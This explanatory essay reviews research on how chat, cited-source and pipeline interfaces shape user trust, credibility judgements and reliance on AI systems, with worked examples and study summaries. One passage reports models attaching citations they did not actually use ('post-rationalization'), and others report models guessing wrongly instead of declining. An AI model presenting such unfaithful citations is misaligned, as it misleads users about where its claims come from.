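# How Interface Structure and Cited Sources Affect User Trust in AI Systems

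## What do grounding, structure and trust mean, and how is trust measured?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Most people use them through free-form chat, where the user types any request and the model replies, with no set steps or format. The reply reads smoothly whether or not it is true. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false, or that has no support in the model's sources, a hallucination. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with conversational agents, attributes hallucinations to the fact that models generate plausible text, which is not necessarily factual.

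Two other ways of presenting model output give the reader more information for judging it. One cites references for the output. The other runs every request through a fixed pipeline, a sequence of predefined steps whose intermediate results the user can usually see or edit. Suppose a pharmacist wants a summary of the evidence on whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65.

In free-form chat, she types the question and gets a four-paragraph answer, which may include the name of a trial and an average drop in blood pressure. Nothing on the screen shows where that figure came from, and if she asks, the model produces another reply of the same kind.

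AI systems usually produce answers with references through retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection, here perhaps a database of medical papers, for the passages that best match her question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, and the interface displays numbered links beside the sentences. The search may have missed the most important trial, and the model may have misreported the one it found, but she can open a link and compare the sentence with its source.

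The pipeline version first turns her question into search terms. It then lists the trials it finds, removes those that fail set criteria (for example, wrong age group or no control group), fills a table with the dose, number of patients and effect in each remaining trial, and writes the summary from the table. She can correct a wrong dose in the table before the pipeline writes the summary. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system of this kind for fact-checking, which splits a claim into smaller claims and shows the documents retrieved for each.

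Real products combine these features. A chat window can display citations, and a pipeline can end in a chat window, so an experiment that compares "chat" with "structure" may vary several features at once.

### Grounding and the display of a citation

*Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of practical problems in using the models, calls a response grounded when a reader can attribute every claim in it to a document in a chosen knowledge base, which may be a company's own files or the entire web. The survey treats citations as an additional feature that lets users check the claims. A grounded answer may therefore have no links, and an answer with links may not be based on any of the linked documents, though readers can easily assume that it is.

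Grounding is also different from truth. If the pharmacist's database includes a trial with a mistaken result, a summary that reports the trial exactly is grounded but false. A chat reply written from training alone may be true even though it isn't based on any retrieved source.

Some fields define grounding more strictly. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of AI tools for legal research, sorts correct answers into grounded, ungrounded (the key propositions have no citation) and misgrounded (the answer misreads the cited source, or the source does not apply). Under that scheme, an answer that accurately reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded, although a computer scientist would call it grounded in the documents the model received. Figures for "groundedness" from the two fields are therefore comparable only after checking how each defines the term.

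Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish citation correctness, meaning that the cited document supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, meaning that the model used the document to produce the statement. A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model produces a statement from its existing knowledge and attaches a passage that fits, which they call post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found a much lower rate, roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the set-up.

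A correct but unfaithful citation still serves its main purpose for the pharmacist, since she can check the sentence against the paper. But she cannot infer from one good citation that the next sentence also came from the literature. Most audits of cited answers measure only correctness, using citation recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement).

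### Trust, credibility, confidence and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for describing users' trust comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Reliance, the act of using the automation or accepting its output, is a behaviour, and trust does not always lead to it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on systems they do not much trust.

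Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires that ask participants how far they agree with statements about the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) lists general scales from automation research and newer ones for AI, such as the Trust in AI Scale, which has separate parts for qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency. According to the paper, the main weakness of such work is that many studies record trust as a single overall self-report, when the important question is how trust compares with what the system can do. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which tests trust questionnaires for validity, calls trust warranted when it matches the system's trustworthiness and unwarranted when it doesn't. A high questionnaire score alone doesn't show which kind of trust a participant has.

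Perceived credibility is a person's judgment of a particular piece of content, not of the system as a whole. To measure it, a researcher might show a pharmacist one summary from an AI tool and ask her to rate how accurate and how believable it is. She may trust the tool in general but doubt this summary, or the reverse, and an interface can change her rating of either one without changing the other.

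Confidence has two meanings in this literature, and researchers do not always specify which they mean. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then state the probability that the answer was right. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.46 and the reader gives it 0.95. The models tested are now old, but the measure has an advantage over a questionnaire because researchers can compare the stated probabilities with the share of answers that were right. In other studies, "confidence" means how sure users are of their own final decision, which can be high even when they have rejected the AI's advice.

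Researchers can also measure reliance, either by observing what people do or by asking them about it. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers use either a dashboard or a chat interface, then asked how willing they would be to base further decisions on it. They call this intended reliance and place it before the behaviour itself. According to Lee and See, lack of time or the effort involved can still keep people from acting on an intention, so a stated willingness to rely is no substitute for a count of what people accepted.

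Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers also count how often users follow an AI's predictions, and that some papers call this trust calibration while others call it appropriate reliance. It is therefore safest for readers to ignore the label and check what the experimenters recorded.

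### Calibrated trust

Lee and See wanted to explain two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. More trust would have made the first case worse and might have helped in the second, so the aim must be to match trust to the system's capability rather than to raise trust. Lee and See call this match calibration. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

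Trust can be calibrated in this sense on average and still be of little use, so they add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. Suppose the pharmacist's tool is right 95% of the time on common drugs and 55% of the time on rare ones, but she estimates 77% for common drugs and 73% for rare ones. With equal numbers of each, her overall estimate is exactly right. But her estimates differ by only 4 percentage points when the tool's accuracy differs by 40, so she will trust it too much on rare drugs and too little on common ones.

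Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. If her trust has high functional specificity, she trusts the tool's search but doubts its reading of dosage tables. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes when the tool's capability changes, such as after a software update or when her question moves from adults to infants. Lee and See argue that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity together reduce both misuse and disuse.

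Lee and See's account also suggests why presentation might affect trust. They distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how it operates) and purpose (why someone built it). People infer one kind from another. A visible pipeline provides almost entirely information about process, and a list of sources provides mostly the same kind. A user without a record of the tool's past accuracy will tend to infer performance from process, and whether that inference holds depends on the tool. Lee and See warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust.

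### Measuring reliance

The simplest behavioural measures record how much users accept the AI's advice, but not whether the advice was good. The agreement fraction is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share in which the user abandons a first answer after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is the distance the user moves from the first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. A user who first says 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75.

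To bring that in, one has to split the cases by whether the output was right and compute acceptance separately in each group:

- Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts.
- Underreliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects.
- Discrimination is the share of right outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted.

An invented example shows how much these can differ from trust. A system gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. When users reject an answer, they do the task themselves and get it right 60% of the time. Three interfaces present the same 100 answers in different ways, and users say they trust interface A most.

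| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Overall acceptance | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Overreliance | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Final correct results | 79.6 | 84 | 76 |

The last row is the number of right answers accepted plus 60% of all answers rejected. For A that is 76 + 0.6 × 6 = 79.6, for B 72 + 0.6 × 20 = 84, and for C 64 + 0.6 × 20 = 76.

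Users trust A most and accept nearly all its answers, yet they end up with slightly fewer right answers than the 80 they would have had by accepting all 100 unread. After rejecting an answer, users find the right one only 60% of the time, so rejecting a right answer loses 0.4 right answers on average, and rejecting a wrong one gains 0.6. Users of A reject four right answers and two wrong ones, for a net loss of 0.4. Users of B reject eight right answers and twelve wrong ones, for a net gain of 4.

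Interface C's users accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, so they do no better than if they accepted 80% of answers at random. They would do better to accept every answer. Yet they look perfectly calibrated when only overall rates are compared, because they accept 80% of the answers of a system that is right 80% of the time. Overall acceptance also can't distinguish C from B, whose users accept 80% of answers too, but accept most of the right ones and fewer than half of the wrong ones.

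Figliè and colleagues collect several published criteria for excessive reliance, which disagree in the same way. By one criterion, reliance is excessive when the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy, which is true of A but not of C. By another, it is excessive when users accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which is true of none of the three, even though A's users accept 18 of 20 wrong suggestions.

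*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits a user's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, an all-knowing user would accept the 80 right answers, reject the 20 wrong ones and finish with 92 correct results. Users of A accept 94 answers, and the best possible result at that rate is 83.6. Of the 12.4 results they miss, 8.4 are therefore due to accepting too many answers and 4 to accepting the wrong ones. Users of B and C accept 80 answers, the ideal number, so their shortfalls of 8 and 16 are entirely discrimination loss. These losses would be smaller by the paper's more realistic standard, a rational user who sees only what the participants saw.

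The example assumes that users have a 60% chance of success after any rejection, but in a yes-or-no task, a person who rejects a right answer is certain to be wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by starting from the user's own first judgment and looking at cases where the advice disagrees with it. They use signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. The hit rate is how often people follow correct advice, and the false-alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice. Together, these rates give separate measures of sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias, the general readiness to accept advice of any quality.

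Their ten datasets contain more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. They kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, for a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Discrimination, the difference between the two adoption rates, was therefore about 14 points, and rejecting good advice was the larger error. The AI mostly gave short verdicts, though, and people may be more willing to change their answers when they read a page of fluent prose.

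Most experiments now record the user's first judgment, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Without that record, a user who already knew the answer and agrees with the AI counts as relying on it. The first judgment also allows two stricter measures. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which users switch to the AI's answer when their first judgment was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which users keep their first judgment when it was right and the AI was wrong.

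The choice of denominator can greatly change a reported percentage. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports overreliance of 1.7% and underreliance of 3.9%. The overreliance figure is not directly comparable with interface B's 40%, because it is a share of all cases where the humans were initially correct, including those where the AI was also correct and could not have misled them. Dividing by the number of wrong AI answers, as in the table, could give a very different percentage.

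Measured appropriate reliance can rise even when users get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, accepting more advice overall is enough to raise appropriate reliance. The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as an improved ability to tell right advice from wrong.

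All of these rates assume that users accept or reject an output whole and that the output can be marked right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that open chat breaks both assumptions. The pharmacist may keep the summary's conclusion, delete one trial and rewrite a dose, and the model's first reply may have shaped her later questions. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, scoring acceptance component by component, logging whether users click on sources, and planting known errors to see who catches them. This is laborious but possible for a drug summary, because someone can look up whether each claim is correct. Career or relationship advice can't be checked this way, so they propose judging whether the person reached their goal, which may take weeks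 to find out.

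## Why do some users find free-form chat unreliable?

People who distrust chat often can't tell how far to rely on an answer, even when they see nothing wrong with it. The same question may get a different answer the next day, and a small change in wording can change the result. The reply also doesn't show what it is based on or which parts are guesses.

Much of the first-hand detail comes from *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a small study in Italy and Britain. Its 20 participants solved four tasks about a simulated factory, two with a dashboard of charts and tables and two with a chatbot. Both tools gave access to the same invented production data. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and could search, filter and add up the data itself. Two tasks required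 finding a particular fact, and the two harder ones required making a choice, such as which cutting machine would benefit most from switching itself off when idle. Participants then filled in a questionnaire and explained their answers in interviews.

### What users object to

Several participants had more confidence in the dashboard because it showed the values behind a conclusion, while the chatbot gave only the conclusion. One participant wanted to know whether the chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation before believing its answers. If it did, there would at least be source material to check an answer against, though the answer could still be wrong. *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (Veisi, Englert and colleagues, 2024) also reports transparency among the main concerns about ChatGPT, based on a survey of 111 people and interviews with 38 experts.

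Participants also said that the chatbot worked well for anyone who could phrase a request properly, but they doubted that everyone could. An unclear request led to rounds of clarification and rephrasing. Figliè and colleagues did not measure how much the wording changed the answers, so this is evidence of what users believe about chat. Still, the belief is enough to create doubt, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the data contain nothing better or whether another phrasing would have produced a better one.

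Users can easily miss the limits of what a chat system covers, because a text box accepts any question and the reply about a rare drug can read just like the reply about a common one. A dashboard makes its limits easier to see, since it has no chart for what it doesn't cover. In March 2023, Capra and Arguello watched ten students use web search next to a GPT-3.5 chat window that displayed no sources (*How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, 2023). A student with a background in biology expected to recognise a wrong answer on the biology task. Two others found chat most helpful on the topics they knew least about, where they were least likely to catch a mistake.

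### Useful, but not for decisions that need confidence

Even so, 12 of the 20 participants in the factory study rated the chatbot more useful than the dashboard, while two rated the dashboard higher and six rated them equally. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = .0038). But participants were evenly split on confidence, with eight more confident in the chatbot, eight more confident in the dashboard, and four choosing both.

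A differently worded question about confidence showed a much larger gap between the two tools. When Figliè and colleagues asked which interface people would choose in a situation that called for confidence, 18 chose the dashboard, two chose both and nobody chose the chatbot alone. The paper's test for this item gives p = 1, but only because it tested whether people preferred the chatbot. If the 18 had each picked one of the two tools at random, the chance of all of them picking the dashboard would have been about 1 in 260,000. For speed, the same people favoured the chatbot by 15 to 3. The second confidence question may have made them think of decisions they would have to defend to someone else, a concern that also came up in the interviews.

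Participants who felt unsure with the dashboard often blamed their own inexperience, and sometimes the tool's confusing design. Those who felt unsure with the chatbot more often blamed the system, which they found opaque and possibly inconsistent, and only sometimes their own phrasing. Users who blame their inexperience can expect to improve with practice and have little reason to trust the tool less, unlike those who blame the system.

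The study found no sign that people's greater confidence in the dashboard came with better decisions. On one of the two harder tasks, people made better choices with the chatbot (p = .03), and on the other three tasks there was no clear difference. However, only ten people used each interface on each task, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

Participants often completed a task with a chatbot answer whose accuracy they doubted, which the paper describes as provisional reliance. Some first asked the same question again to see whether the answer stayed the same, and others challenged the answer and lost confidence when it changed. Because of these checks, chat saved them less effort. These participants would appear trusting if trust were measured by how many answers they accepted, but doubtful if it were measured by a questionnaire.

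Eighteen of the 20 participants had a background in computer science and probably knew more than most people about how chatbots fail. The tasks were short and had no real consequences. One of the researchers holds a senior post at the company that supplied the dashboard. In a separate paper, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues tested industrial decision-makers instead.

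### Why answers vary, and what agreement is worth

The variation that users notice arises because the program picks each word at random, according to probabilities that the model assigns to every candidate. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the program will pick the third in about one run in ten. Each word depends on the ones before it, so that one pick can change the rest of the reply.

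A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as T approaches zero the program picks the most likely word every time. A low temperature therefore makes replies more consistent but not more accurate. If the most likely word begins a false statement, the user will get that false statement more often. Spreadsheet users, who expect a formula to return the same value every time, also object to this randomness.

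An ordinary chat window hides the variation because it shows one reply per question. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested what happens when people see more of it. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, was given one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, a logic puzzle about siblings, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. Participants first answered alone, then answered again after reading each of the following: a single GPT-4 response, ten responses to the same question, and ten responses with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Half saw the single response first, and half last.

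The number of responses had no significant effect on questionnaire scores for trust, workload or how human the system seemed. In interviews, however, some participants said they trusted the model more when its explanations on the Jupiter question differed but the core answer stayed the same. One said of such agreement, "I wouldn't even check Google." The responses to the puzzle contradicted one another, and a participant who admitted being inclined to believe a single response decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

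Some participants did not see disagreement between responses as a warning. One took the varied accounts of the lightbulb as a sign of wide knowledge, whether or not all the facts were true. Another, who had asked for advice, trusted the system more with ten responses because there was always something to approve of. With four or five people per question, the experiment could have detected only large effects. Averaging over all questions would also partly cancel the effects if matching answers raised trust on one question and conflicting answers lowered it on another.

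Users are right, up to a point, to take agreement between repeated answers as a good sign. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and answers 70 correctly every time. On another 20, it picks at random among ten equally likely answers, one of which is right. On the remaining 10, it repeats a common error from its training text every time. If a user asks each question once, 72 answers will be right on average. If the user asks each question twice and keeps only the answers that match, about 82 remain, and 86% of those are right. Asking ten times eliminates nearly all the random guesses and raises the figure to 87.5%. Asking more times can't raise it further, because the model gives the same ten wrong answers each time.

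The sibling puzzle is a real example. Keira, the oldest child in her family, has a brother, and so does Clarissa, the youngest in hers, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. Yet of the ten GPT-4 responses that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming Keira, and two of those eight later contradict that opening and end with Clarissa. A reader who trusted the most common opening answer would have chosen the wrong person. GPT-4 is an old model, but any model that has learned a mistake well can repeat it in every response.

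Asking again within the same conversation, as some of the factory participants did, is an even weaker test. Chat systems commonly send the model the earlier exchange with each new message, as Capra and Arguello's system did, so the second answer is not independent of the first. The model may repeat an error because it is already in the conversation, or abandon a correct answer because the user's challenge reads like a correction. Starting a new conversation avoids both problems, but not the errors that the model makes consistently.

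### Are the doubts warranted?

For the suspicion that a model guesses when it doesn't know, the answer depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI systems, puts factual questions to models in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" has an exact definition:

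incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of a model's failures, not of all its answers, in which it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know.

When a model doesn't know an answer, it can decline to respond or guess and get it wrong. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the share of questions not answered correctly that models got wrong instead of declining. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The share was even higher for Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46 (the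 percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect). It must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it failed to get right.

The same arithmetic gives the share of offered answers that are wrong, which is probably the number a user would want. The last column leaves out partial answers, and the figures for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 partly follow from their net scores.

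| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

A rate of 50% for Opus 5.5 means that about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 for Argon. Argon also left far more questions unanswered. The pharmacist, who can look up a missing fact but may not notice a false one, would be safer with Argon. Someone who checks every answer would get more right answers from Fable 5.1. When a model declines to answer, the user learns where its knowledge ends, which is otherwise hidden in chat.

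These percentages would probably be lower for everyday questions, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from the benchmark that had become too easy. They also concern factual recall, whereas a chatbot that looks up figures in a factory's database, like the one Figliè and colleagues studied, can fail in other ways, such as choosing the wrong column.

Users also can't rely for long on what they know about a model, because hallucination rates change between versions. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On the revised version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can replace one model with the next without changing anything in the chat window. Published figures can also confuse users. Fortune (2026) reported that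 OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company soon changed to 2%. The wide gap between 2% and about 50% suggests that OpenAI and Artificial Analysis use the same label for different measures.

A single attitude to "chatbots" can't fit all of these systems. In Lee and See's terms, the trust of a person who trusts every chatbot equally has no resolution. That person will needlessly reject Argon's answers if their caution suits Opus 5.5, and will accept too many of Opus 5.5's mistakes if their trust suits Argon.

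## Does the chat format make false content more believable?

People who say they distrust chatbots may still believe a chatbot's false answer. To test whether the chat format contributes to this, researchers show different groups the same text as a chat reply, an encyclopedia entry or a news article. Because the text is the same, a difference in ratings has to come from the format.

### Identical texts in different formats

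In an early test, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found that 606 participants judged short texts about equally credible whether they appeared as screenshots of ChatGPT, screenshots of Wikipedia or plain text. The texts covered topics such as malware and the US Senate. But the researchers had checked the ChatGPT-written texts and found no major mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about false content. The screenshots also couldn't show ChatGPT typing out its answers, so the study didn't test whether that affects credibility.

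Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) added errors and moving text in two experiments with 1,222 people in Britain, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They registered their predictions and analysis plans in advance. Participants received answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read Wikipedia pages, another watched recordings of ChatGPT typing the answers, and a third watched videos of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, speaking them.

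Half of the answers each person received were accurate, and half contained errors. Some errors were false facts, and others were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it would not notice them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. Anderl and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up, so the ratings reflect reading or listening alone.

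The important measure is the gap between the ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers, which is to ratings what discrimination is to acceptance. This gap was smaller for Alexa than for Wikipedia in both experiments (p < .001 and p = .008). For ChatGPT's typed text, the gap was not clearly different from Wikipedia's in the first experiment (556 people, p = .212) but was smaller in the second (666 people, p = .029).

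These results fall on opposite sides of the usual .05 threshold, but they conflict less than they seem to. Anderl and colleagues did not predict the effect for typed chat until the second experiment, after the first experiment's results had suggested it. If both results point the same way, as this suggests, pooling the two p-values by Stouffer's method gives about .015. The second experiment also dropped a question about the number of bones in the body, on which people in the ChatGPT and Alexa groups had rated the accurate answer slightly below the false one. Dropping it should, if anything, have made the effect harder to find. So there is fair evidence that typed chat makes errors harder to notice, though it is weaker than the evidence for speech, and the effect is small. The interaction of format and accuracy explained 3% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the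 second, after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared, or η²p).

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a larger effect for health claims. The 405 participants read four texts in Polish, shown as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum thread. Two were true: warm foot baths can help bring down a fever, and vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

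| Mean credibility rating | Article | ChatGPT | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True texts | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| False texts | 2.17 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Gap between true and false | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

People found the false texts more credible as chat than as an article (p < .001), but the format made no measurable difference to ratings of the true texts. The interaction between format and truth had an effect size of η²p = 0.07. Averaged over all four texts, ratings for chat and article did not clearly differ (p = .199).

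The false texts still scored below the midpoint of 3 in every format, so the average reader leaned towards disbelief even in chat, though less firmly. The forum raised the ratings of false texts even more than chat did, so the effect isn't limited to AI. The forum posts came with voting buttons and a username that hinted at medical expertise, and the article had a photograph, so the formats differed in more than whether they were conversations. Because there was no plain-text group, the experiment can't show whether chat makes readers less critical or an article makes them more critical.

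The study also used only four texts. Two were false, so if readers reacted unusually to the one about urine therapy, that would skew half of the evidence on false content. Each text received a single rating, and participants read screenshots instead of asking their own questions. Of the participants, 80% were women, and most were recruited through a university.

### Why a conversation might lower a reader's guard

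One proposed mechanism is social presence, the feeling of dealing with another intelligent being. People in conversation normally assume that the other person is trying to be truthful, and they may do the same with a machine that appears to talk. Text that appears bit by bit may be enough to prompt this. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), a study of AI writing tools, found that participants attributed human-like qualities to different ways of displaying text. In Anderl and colleagues' two experiments, participants rated social presence on a seven-point scale at 3.7 and 3.5 for ChatGPT, and at 2.5 and 2.6 for Wikipedia.

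Another possible explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a message. People tend to find easy messages more credible. But fluency can't explain much of the difference between typed chat and an encyclopedia, because the words were identical and participants found the two about equally easy to understand. Alexa was harder to follow than either, yet people found its answers more credible than Wikipedia's. Fluency may matter more outside the laboratory, where models generate their own wording. Huschens and colleagues also compared texts written by ChatGPT with the openings of Wikipedia articles, and readers found ChatGPT's clearer and more engaging, though no more competent or trustworthy.

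Anderl and colleagues tested these ideas with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through a third variable. In both experiments, conversational formats raised social presence, and people who reported more social presence also gave higher credibility ratings. Greater fluency was also associated with higher credibility, but the conversational formats, taken together, lowered fluency, so their indirect effect on credibility through fluency was negative.

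Social presence is therefore the better supported of the two, but the evidence for it is limited. The experimenters did not vary presence directly, so some other difference between people could have raised both presence and credibility. Participants reported presence only once, after rating all the answers. Adding the proposed mechanisms to the model hardly reduced the direct effect of format, perhaps because their positive and negative effects cancelled out. The analysis also predicted how credible people found the answers overall, so it does not explain why they were worse at telling true from false.

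*The Decision to Verify* provides a more direct test because it deliberately varied a social cue. In the experiment, 199 people answered six factual questions alongside a chatbot set up to give wrong initial answers to half the questions. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm (p = .030).

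The warm chatbot also seems to have increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though this result fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = .057). Warmth therefore looks more like a change in response bias (readiness to agree) than a loss of sensitivity. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, by contrast, found that only false texts became more believable. Social cues can apparently make people more ready to agree, but that alone would not explain the smaller gap in belief between true and false texts.

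A third account draws on truth-default theory, according to which people assume messages are honest until something makes them suspicious. Under the related but stronger Spinozan model, people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes time and attention. If conversation makes readers more likely to skip that step, it should make false texts more believable but not true ones, which need no rejecting. The results of the health experiment fit this prediction.

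However, both theories apply to articles as much as to chat, so they predict a difference between formats only if conversation discourages the second step. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero did not measure this. The nearest evidence comes from Anderl and colleagues, who found no difference between formats in how much mental effort participants reported. Readers in the health experiment rated even the true texts close to the midpoint, which doesn't look like acceptance by default. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

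### People who use chat themselves

Someone who types a question has a reason to care about the answer and can ask follow-up questions, which might make them more critical or more trusting than someone reading a screenshot. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, watched 22 people in Germany research four health questions while thinking aloud. The screen had web search on one side and a GPT-3.5 chat without sources on the other, and participants could use either or both. They answered each question before and after searching and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

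| Question | Right answer | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

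Confidence rose by at least two points on every question, including the two on which participants did worse after searching than before. After searching, 19 of the 22 participants answered the traction question incorrectly and 21 answered the melatonin question correctly, but average confidence was higher for traction.

The chat format is probably not the main cause of these errors. On all four questions, searching moved people towards "yes, the treatment works", which was right for two and wrong for two. Participants who used only chat ended with the right answer in 13 of 17 cases (76%), and those who used only web search in 20 of 26 (77%). The comparison is rough, because people chose their own tools and more often used both on the two hardest questions, but chat did not appear to do worse. Misleading material on the web or in the model's training text could have caused the same errors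 with either tool.

People did check less with chat. A participant tried to verify the answer in only one of the 17 chat-only cases, by asking the chat for studies, and ended up with the right answer. Some people accepted a reply because it sounded logical or because reading web pages seemed like too much work. One said the chat gave no source and there was no way to check it, then added, "I would actually trust 100% what the right-side ChatAI says." GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current products often show links, so the error rates don't carry over to them.

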